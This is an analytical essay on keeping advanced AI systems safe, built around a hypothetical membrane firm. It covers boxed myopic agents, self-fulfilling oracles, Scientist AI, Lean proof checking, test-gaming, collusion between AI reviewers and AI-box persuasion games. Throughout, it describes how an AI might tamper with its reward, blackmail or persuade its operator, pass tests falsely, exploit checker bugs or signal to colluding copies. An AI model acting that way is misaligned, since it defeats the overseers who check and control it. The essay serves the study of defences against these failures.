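A design is easier to score if somebody can read it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), that allows this by sealing a human operator in a room with the computer it runs on. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

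BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Taking over a power station next week would not increase that reward, so a system that plans this way has no reason to try, however clever it is.

The membrane firm could put a small workshop in the room. The operator would read the recipe, make a sheet, pump salt water through it, type in the results and give a reward, all before opening the door. This avoids the counterfactual oracle's difficulty with designs, but a sheet that starts to leak solvent after five years would still earn the full reward.

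Cohen and colleagues found a gap in their own argument. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and its observations fit two theories: the reward is the number the operator types, or it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers have always matched because nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI adopts the second theory, it may have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. A causal diagram that shows no benefit in outside influence is therefore not enough, because the system acts on its own model of the world, which may differ from the diagram.

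They deal with this through BoMAI's prior, the weight it gives each possible model of the world before it has any evidence. A model that can use up to ℓ cells of memory to predict events within an episode gets a weight proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

With β = ½, ten extra cells of memory make a model about a thousand times less probable at the start. This penalty is meant to favor models that predict only the room, on the assumption that doing so takes less memory than predicting the room and the outside world together. It applies only within episodes, so between episodes a model can use unlimited memory to work out what happened outside.

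They call a model "benign" if the rewards in it don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions caused. Their main safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1.

With enough experience, the model that BoMAI considers most probable becomes accurate. If β is small enough, that model will also, with high probability, eventually use no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, so with high probability the model BoMAI uses is eventually benign.

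That last assumption is plausible but unproven. Cohen and colleagues support it with the finding that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simple control tasks and games, those built for larger environments used more memory. This is much weaker than showing that a model of a locked room is always smaller than a model of the room plus one altered memory cell. The theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and the setup depends on the room actually being sealed.

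BoMAI's initial list of possible world models must also include the true one. To guarantee this, the list has to be enormous, for example every process a computer could simulate, and no real machine could work through it. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the idealised method for playing games perfectly that came before practical game-playing programs.

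The theorem also guarantees good behaviour only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period is safe too, because BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. A present-day language model would learn about the outside world first, from training text that covers power stations, computer memory and human weaknesses, and only later learn that opening the door ends its rewards.

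Current training resembles BoMAI in that developers often train language models with rewards for separate episodes. If each reward reinforces only the actions in its own episode, nothing directly reinforces a plan that earns its reward in a later one. But a neural network doesn't choose from an explicit list of world models with a known penalty for memory, and developers can't look up whether it has come to treat the reward as what the operator types, the stored number, or neither. The theorem doesn't apply to such a network, although keeping the door locked until the episode ends would still be a sensible precaution.

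Even if everything works as intended, BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, which leads to correct answers only as far as the operator can tell them from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument against the earlier proposal. That is reasonable for a research plan, but less so for a proposal that has already been carried out, such as a membrane installed in a city's water supply.

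"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern, since BoMAI could demand a high reward by threatening to cause damage outside. The paper answers that BoMAI can reach the outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This works if the operator recognises the threat and is willing to throw away the week's design.

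### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Many forecasters publish their predictions and are judged by what happens afterwards. Economists and sociologists have known since at least the 1920s that a public prediction can cause or prevent the event it describes. The same effect undermines the usual ways of rewarding an AI system for accuracy.

Let r(p) be the true probability of an event after an oracle has announced the probability p. The announcement is self-consistent if r(p) = p. Suppose the oracle pays a penalty equal to the square of its error, so that it pays (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is

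(p − r(p))² + r(p)(1 − r(p)).

The first term is the penalty for announcing something untrue. The second depends on how uncertain the event is, and it is zero when the event is certain or impossible. An oracle that can't influence events can reduce only the first term. If its announcements can affect events, it can also reduce the second by making those events more predictable.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the oracle announces 0%, and that chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the announcement, so that r(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is 40%, and its expected penalty is 0.24. If the oracle announces 0%, the true chance is 20% and the expected penalty is 0.20, the lowest for any announcement. The oracle therefore gets its best expected score by saying that the bank can't fail, even though the scoring rule was designed to reward honesty.

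A different scoring rule can bring the best announcement closer to the truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a general formula for proper scoring rules,

S(F, o) = G(o) + (F − o)G′(o),

where G is any smooth, strictly convex curve and F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the announcement affects the outcome, we replace F with r(o) to get the expected score, and setting the derivative to zero gives

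o − r(o) = r′(o) × G′(o) ÷ G″(o).

The left side is the gap between the announcement and the truth. If we choose G(o) = e^(ko), the fraction G′/G″ equals 1/k, so a large k makes the gap small. With k = 50, the oracle in the bank example does best by announcing 42%, when the true chance is 41%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that scoring rules can make the gap as small as we like for yes-or-no questions if the oracle's influence is limited, but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

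Better scoring doesn't help when several forecasts would each prove correct if announced. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 10% scares them off and proves correct, while 90% attracts money and also proves correct, as does 80%, though only precariously. The expected score of a self-consistent forecast is G(p), so the exponential rule scores 90% highest because it is the largest of the three. That suits the founder, but if the question were whether a bank will collapse, the same rule would favour the highest chance of collapse. Under the squared penalty, 10% and 90% tie, so the startup's future depends on how the oracle breaks ties.

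Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule, so the oracle has nothing to decide. Under fairly mild conditions on how people react, the rule gives an interval. One end is the chance of success if the oracle gives no information. The other is the forecast the founder would reach by asking, letting everyone react, and asking again until the answer stopped changing. If her chance with no information is 40%, repeated asking lowers the forecast to 10%, so the oracle reports "10% to 40%". A variant that includes every self-consistent forecast would report "10% to 90%", which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but gives her very little information.

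The rule removes one kind of discretion, but somebody still has to choose between the two versions, and the oracle has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate those reactions. Only the announced answer has an outcome to compare with the prediction, so the oracle could be wrong about the others for a long time before anyone noticed.

Whether today's models would learn to steer events this way depends on how developers train them. A model that learns to predict old text can't change what people have already written, so its training doesn't reward influence over events. Developers do reward influence when they train a model on outcomes that its own forecasts affected, or when they keep the version with the best record. Suppose the membrane firm publishes polymer price forecasts from ten versions of a model in turn and keeps the most accurate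 one. It may end up with the version whose forecasts moved the market most, even though no version had that goal.

If the membrane firm builds only the designs that its forecaster rates highly, it never finds out when a low rating was wrong. It could find out by sometimes building a design that the forecaster has rejected, though many of those membranes would be bad.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They identify intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness as three properties of agents. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals of its own. It would combine a world model, which produces causal theories to explain the evidence, with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

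By July 2026, the plan had become a detailed specification. Its central component, now called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on oracles, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence assumed to exist already. They would train the system inside the box, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop any preferences.

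The first part of the method changes the training data to show who said what, because most text records somebody's statement, which may be false or self-serving. The sentence "this polymer is harmless" in a company brochure would become "the company stated in 2025 that this polymer is harmless". Whether the polymer is harmless becomes a separate, unobserved fact, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. When the firm asks about the polymer, it asks about that fact rather than about what a company would say. Likewise, a plea for freedom in a novel becomes evidence about its author and characters instead of an example for the Predictor to imitate.

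Bengio and colleagues call the second part consequence-invariant training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and nothing in the process rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out picking the version whose published forecasts turned out best, as the membrane firm did with its price forecasts. Developers may record later events as data for a future Predictor, but not use them to adjust or select the current one.

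They also give a mathematical version of this requirement. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely before anyone uses the Predictor, and we swap their labels everywhere. A consequence-invariant Predictor would give the same answers with the labels swapped. To illustrate, they describe a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with odds that depend on the Predictor's published forecast. A Predictor that steered the number towards +10 from both sides would treat up and down differently, so the condition rules it out. A Predictor that steered towards zero would pass, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged, so the condition gives no protection when the feared outcome is the symmetrical one.

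Ordinary software around the Predictor, called the scaffold, controls the release of answers. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is above a set limit, it withholds the answer. The scaffold also chooses between self-consistent forecasts, using written criteria that people can audit, such as choosing the one with less predicted harm. Heitzig offers the set-valued rule as a candidate for this step.

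The main safety result is a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If Predictors were drawn at random before training and sorted into bands by how well they fit the data, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C.

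The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many related questions, and that few Predictors would happen to make such coordinated errors. This argument compares only Predictors that fit the data equally well. Training routinely finds rare things, such as networks that can translate French, but that is a poor objection because translating French improves the fit and coordinated lying does not.

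The argument for C is less convincing. Training favours some kinds of network over others that fit equally well, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. If planning helps with prediction, networks containing a planner with its own goals might be one of the favoured kinds. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a planner would either show up in the Predictor's stated reasoning or cause patterns of error that raise its training loss. They accept, however, that the Predictor might hold beliefs it never states, and they say that consequence-invariant training is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

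*AI and World Models* (2026) criticises the use of neural networks in the 2025 plan, because there is no tractable theory of what such a network has learned and so no way to prove general results about it. The newer bound partly avoids this objection by covering the whole range of networks that training might produce, without analysing any particular one. But a firm relying on the bound would still have to estimate C and R for real networks without a tractable theory of what they have learned.

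Scientist AI differs from the other designs because it would replace current training methods, which Bengio and colleagues blame for giving models hidden goals. The Predictor would not start from an existing language model, so it would not inherit that model's habits, but it would also lose the starting point that makes today's systems capable. The specification lists what the step that labels the training data must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm for it. To gather evidence, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with their method and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. A good result would be encouraging, but that model would have started with the habits that the full design is meant to exclude.

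The guarantee also doesn't cover many of the membrane firm's worries, including mistakes caused by too little data or computing time, deliberate misuse, hidden instructions in the questions, and agents that use the Predictor as a component. For example, a gap in the toxicology data could lead the Predictor to rate a toxic membrane as safe without any coordinated deception.

The firm might still use a Predictor to judge designs from another system. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a Predictor in this supervisory role, where it forecasts the consequences of actions that an agent proposes, such as installing a software patch, alongside partly independent controls. For each recipe, the firm would ask the Predictor how likely the sheet is to release solvent within ten years. If nobody has tested the polymer, an honest Predictor should be unsure, and a cautious limit would keep the recipe inside until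 somebody has done the tests.

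## Checking a released design before anyone builds it

How much a check can establish depends on the claim and the kind of output. The membrane firm can use a pump and some salt water to find out in an afternoon whether a new sheet holds back 99% of the salt, but finding out whether the sheet will shed solvent ten years from now would take longer. The table lists the kinds of output from easiest to hardest to check.

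| Output | Who or what checks it | What the check relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A small program that tests every step | The program, the axioms and the formal wording of the theorem | Whether this is the theorem people wanted |
| Program with a specification | A program verifier | The specification, the compiler and the hardware | Anything the specification leaves out |
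| Engineering design | Simulations and test rigs | The simulated physics and the choice of test conditions | Slow failures and untried conditions |
| Biological design | Screening software and laboratory tests | Resemblance to known hazards, and of test organisms to people | New mechanisms and effects on other species |
| Policy recommendation | Experts, past cases and small trials | Their judgement and the likeness of past cases | What would have happened without the policy |

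Moon and Varshney applied formal verification to an agent framework. The method also helps engineers check chip designs, and French researchers have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. But a proof can pass even when the specification restricts nothing important, as happened in Moon and Varshney's tests. A trained AI model is harder to verify because it has no readable code. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains such a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will detect.

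Biological designs can reproduce, change and meet organisms nobody tested them with. A 2025 study in *Science* found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After a patch, it detected about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Policies are the hardest designs to check because nobody can compare the same country with and without the policy. If a system advises a government to change the price of water, the effects appear over years and are hard to separate from those of droughts and elections. Reviewers mostly have to judge the argument, and a capable system may be able to make a bad argument convincing.

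### How Lean checks a stranger's proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* traces such tools to a correspondence between logic and computing, in which a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is a program that takes two even numbers, each paired with its half, and returns their sum paired with half of that sum. Given 6 with 3 and 10 with 5, it returns 16 with 8. The program must also establish that the second number it returns is half the first for all inputs.

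A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from fixed rules and that the whole program has the type that represents the theorem. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. Finding a proof may require searching an enormous number of possibilities, but *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that a checker for MetaMath, a similar system, needs only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof.

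The method was severely tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independently written kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the shared mathematics library built by Lean users, expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

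They did more than run the kernel, because a dishonest author can get a false result accepted in ways the kernel doesn't detect. The author could declare the conclusion as an axiom and then prove the theorem in one line by citing it. Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only three standard axioms. The author could also supply an altered copy of Mathlib in which a familiar name has a different definition, so Sutherland compared the library files with the official ones, byte for byte.

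A subtler author could exploit a mistake in the kernel itself. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such mistakes that year, and that some people wondered whether an agent asked for a proof might exploit one instead of doing the work. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since the same mistake is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

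Finally, the submitted code might attack the computer that checks it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers therefore worked on an inert export of the proof, kept apart from any malicious code in the source files. The membrane firm should likewise inspect its weekly file as data and never run it as a program.

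People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. Luckily, the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. The checkers put it in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so neither he nor Claude had any say in what counted as success.

A sealed system could use this arrangement with an extremely narrow channel. At 40 characters a line, a proof of 17 million lines is about 680 megabytes, or thirteen years of the membrane firm's allowance. If a checker at the boundary checked each proof and then discarded it, only one bit would leave the system, "proved" or "not proved". Mathematicians would not get the explanation, which many of them value more than the answer.

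### The 722 manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, with fewer safeguards in place. They were produced by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 42% of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could have faults.

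A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two papers that depended on it, Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors found so far, and few people have read the papers closely. Some are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked the Riemann proof, told *Scientific American* that he expected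 most results to be right or repairable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The number of attempts is another reason for caution. Suppose the model wrote a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI's selection let through one in a hundred. About 36 of the 372 results would then be wrong, nearly a tenth. The real number may be much lower, but readers can't tell without knowing how the selection worked.

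Some of the formalised results had a different problem, which was that their Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code and reported this problem in about 38 of them, or 13%, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon. One paper claimed to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had supplied some Lean code with each paper and never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but readers could easily assume that it did.

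Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid motion and showed that the Lean version did not correspond to the written argument. An AI system translating a proof can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to anyone who builds on the written argument, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Similarly, the membrane firm would need to test a sheet made from the same recipe it sends to the plant.

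Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. Like Alfonseca and colleagues' containment theorem, this claim concerns every possible text, but people often need to settle only one short statement. The release included a 199-page paper on the zeros of Riemann's zeta function. Its formal statement takes nine lines, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which is short enough for a specialist to read carefully.

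It helps if the specialist also reads the announcement. In late October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the result establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem does not accept unless the solver also proves further properties. If that is right, the press release would be misleading even if Lean verified every line of the proof.

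Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A rule that held back every main result without a complete formal proof would have delayed more than half of the manuscripts, including the three that were withdrawn. Formalising proofs is getting faster, which makes the rule easier to follow. Anthropic needed 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November said it could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The rule would also be hard to meet for papers written by people. While formalising a huge theorem about finite groups, the company Axiom Math reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

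If people also have AI write the statements, they weaken the only part of the check that depends on people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used AI to formalise 18 of the 68 statements in a set of open problems. It reviewed the results but warned that errors might remain.

### Demanding a safety proof with every design

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this kind of checking from theorems to machines. They start from proof-carrying code, which is software supplied with a formal proof that it will meet a stated specification when run. Computers would run the code only if its proof passed a check. "Provable contracts" would apply the same rule to physical equipment, so that a drone would not take off and a DNA synthesiser would not start without a valid proof of safety. An AI system nobody understands could still propose designs, because the proof can be checked without trusting its source.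 People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) develops a family of such approaches. They combine a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety themselves, whereas in Drexler's sealed laboratory that burden would have fallen on the inspectors.

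For the membrane, the world model would cover the polymer, the seawater and the plant. The specification might require that no listed substance exceed its legal limit in the drinking water for ten years. A proof would then show that the limits hold if the model is accurate.

The objection is that nobody has such a model. Tegmark and Omohundro write that physical and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". That is close to true of a computer login, but not of a polymer in seawater. Physicists know the basic equations but can't solve them exactly for so many atoms, and nobody knows everything that will be in the water. Proving that a substance is safe for people would also require a model of the human body. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols in a model, and that models of things like biology are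 nowhere near good enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about the real world.

A modeller can allow for uncertainty by using ranges, for example by letting the reaction rate be anything within a factor of ten of the estimate. But if the ranges are wide enough to cover what the modeller doesn't know, the worst case will often break the limit, and the firm can't prove that the design stays within it.

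I̶n practice the firm could ask for smaller proofs.

It could require a proof that the recipe uses only approved solvents, or that the sheet's support layer can bear twice the working pressure in a standard engineering model. Such proofs don't show whether the chemistry works, but they give the workshop less to test.

### The membrane on the bench

A simulation is the cheapest test and should come first. The firm can use it to reject a recipe whose pores are too wide to stop salt, but a good result is much weaker evidence that a recipe works, especially if the system used the same simulator to find it. Suppose the simulator badly overrates one candidate in 10,000 and the system tries a million. About a hundred candidates will be badly overrated, and if truly excellent membranes are rarer than that, the top-ranked candidate is probably a simulator error. The firm should rerun the design outside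 the boundary on a simulator that works differently and that the system has never used.

The test rig measures how much water passes through this particular sheet and how much salt stays behind. Someone would have to run further tests to learn how a factory's sheets will perform, or what happens when the plant adds chlorine or a cleaning chemical.

Engineers can use heat to speed up slow failures. If a reaction doubles in speed for every 10°C, a sheet at 60°C ages sixteen times as fast as one at 20°C, so sixteen weeks of testing at 60°C equal about five years at 20°C. The rule works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. It is also little help in predicting damage from grit or repeated changes in pressure, which need separate tests.

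To test for toxicity, a laboratory soaks the sheet in water, measures what comes out, and compares the amounts with health limits. This can show whether known substances exceed those limits under the test conditions. A broader chemical scan may reveal an unexpected substance, but someone then has to find out whether it is harmful, and there may be no data on a new compound. The laboratory should soak aged sheets as well as new ones, because some substances may start to leak only as the sheet ages.

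These tests were developed to catch honest mistakes, but a designer who knows the test can aim to pass it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. An AI system could do something similar with a membrane. If it knows the laboratory always uses clean water at 20°C, it could choose a polymer that breaks down only in warm, chlorinated water. The firm can vary the conditions at random, keep some tests out of the system's library, and avoid telling it which test a rejected design failed. It can also install the first sheets in a few removable modules on one small line and keep sampling the water to gather ten years of evidence.

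### Whether checking is easier than designing

All this assumes that people can check designs they couldn't have produced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't inspect a far more capable system's output and tell whether the consequences will be good, because they only partly understand the world it would affect. In his view, no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before using it.

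Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field, and that people could verify contributions to alignment research too.

Mathematics has examples that support both. Mathematicians had failed for more than 160 years to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but computers checked the proof within a day. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, referees spent years on it and still couldn't certify all of it. The Riemann proof could be checked quickly because it was completely formal, and Hales didn't yet have a complete formal proof.

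How hard a physical design is to check depends largely on whether the claim is that it works or that nothing will go wrong. One successful test can show that a sheet turns seawater into drinking water. The claim that no condition in the plant will make the sheet toxic is harder to check, because it could be false in a single condition that nobody tested. Mathematicians can prove claims about every case, which is why checking takes them so little effort. The membrane firm can't, so confirming that a membrane is safe for ten years could take longer than designing it.

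Christiano's observation therefore fits performance better than safety. Most research and development also involves colleagues who aren't trying to hide faults, so that experience is weak evidence about a designer who is. Yudkowsky's opposite conclusion is too strong for a firm that wants a membrane, because the firm can reject any design it doesn't understand and keep using the old one. His argument is much stronger when the people checking believe that rejecting a design would have unacceptable consequences.

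### Asking several systems

A firm that can't check a design itself might ask several AI systems to do it. If each has a 5% chance of passing a bad design and their mistakes are independent, three will all pass it once in 8,000 times. Now suppose that 1% of bad designs have a fault that every system misses, perhaps because they all learned from the same mistaken paper. The chance that all of them pass a bad design is then

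c + (1 − c)pⁿ,

where c is the share of faults that fool everyone, p is each system's chance of missing any other fault, and n is the number of systems. With c = 0.01 and p = 0.05, three systems miss about one bad design in a hundred, and three hundred systems would do hardly any better.

Today's models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement needs interpreting too. When Melissa Lee, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". That was a reason to check the paper more closely, but it didn't establish whether the model or the paper was wrong.

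A shared origin does little harm when the checking AI only operates a reliable tool. Sutherland checked Claude's proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, but the result came from ordinary proof checkers, and dozens of other people reported compiling the same code successfully. The shared origin would have mattered a great deal if Claude had simply read the proof and judged it sound.

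Systems might also approve each other's bad designs on purpose. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate by reasoning about one another, even when people set them up as rivals. Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that collusion is fragile when systems differ in their training, knowledge and tasks, and when any of them can gain by exposing the others. His argument is weakest for two copies of one model, because each can predict what the other would recognise as a signal.

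The membrane firm can test for this by planting faults. It takes a sound recipe, makes it unsafe in a way its chemists understand, and submits it to the reviewing system as though the designer had written it. If the reviewer passes the recipe, it is either careless or colluding, and the firm shouldn't rely on it. A reviewer that catches every planted fault might still collude when it receives a signal that only the real designer would send. The firm can make such signalling harder by using its own software to rewrite every recipe in a fixed format before review, and by choosing a reviewer from a different developer. It still needs the rig and the soaking tests, because the models could all miss the same reaction.

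## The people who read the outputs and grant exceptions

After the tests, somebody at the membrane firm has to approve or refuse the file. The same gatekeeper may get requests for exceptions, such as a second file this week or a connection to an online chemistry database. She can fail because the system persuades her, or because she has stopped paying attention to what she approves. Guarding against one failure can make the other more likely. If she reads every word carefully, she will catch more faults, but the system will also have more chances to persuade her.

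### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky kept meeting people who wanted to seal an AI in a computer and were sure it couldn't talk them into releasing it. In 2002 he offered to play the AI himself. He and a gatekeeper would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours, and he would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

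The players had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards. The AI player can't offer or threaten anything real, but may otherwise lie and argue at will. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. The AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs within the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real.

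People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. Bloom and Multicore also mention 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. They report that both men got out in many but not all of their games.

We can't tell from these results how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents were a random sample, three releases in five games would fit any true rate between about 15% and 95%. They were far from random, since his policy for the standard game was to accept only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game said later that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and was curious about the methods, and he still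 supported boxing.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and say it wouldn't have worked on them. That worry is fair, because after *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) openly discussed the content of a game, a reader commented that he would never have done what the gatekeeper did. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work in a laboratory or only in a game.

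Later games have similar problems. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game between two people who lived together and hadn't registered it in advance. If players announce games only after a surprising result, readers never hear about the others. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default and advises them to commit themselves beforehand. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games as the AI and lost three.

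Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They refute the claim that a firm resolution always protects a gatekeeper, since people who had made one released a human pretending to be an AI, but they don't support much more than that. The rules also leave out the membrane firm's main worry, which is that its gatekeeper, whose job includes accepting blueprints, will accept one for a machine that a real AI could use to get free. The AI player can't win that way, because the gatekeeper must release it knowingly.

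### Persuasion under controlled conditions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion in general. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. A platform randomly paired them with an AI model or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

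The AI models moved people about 13 points further than the control chat did. The table shows how far each human group moved people and how much further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
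| 19 professional canvassers | The topics, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and could win up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

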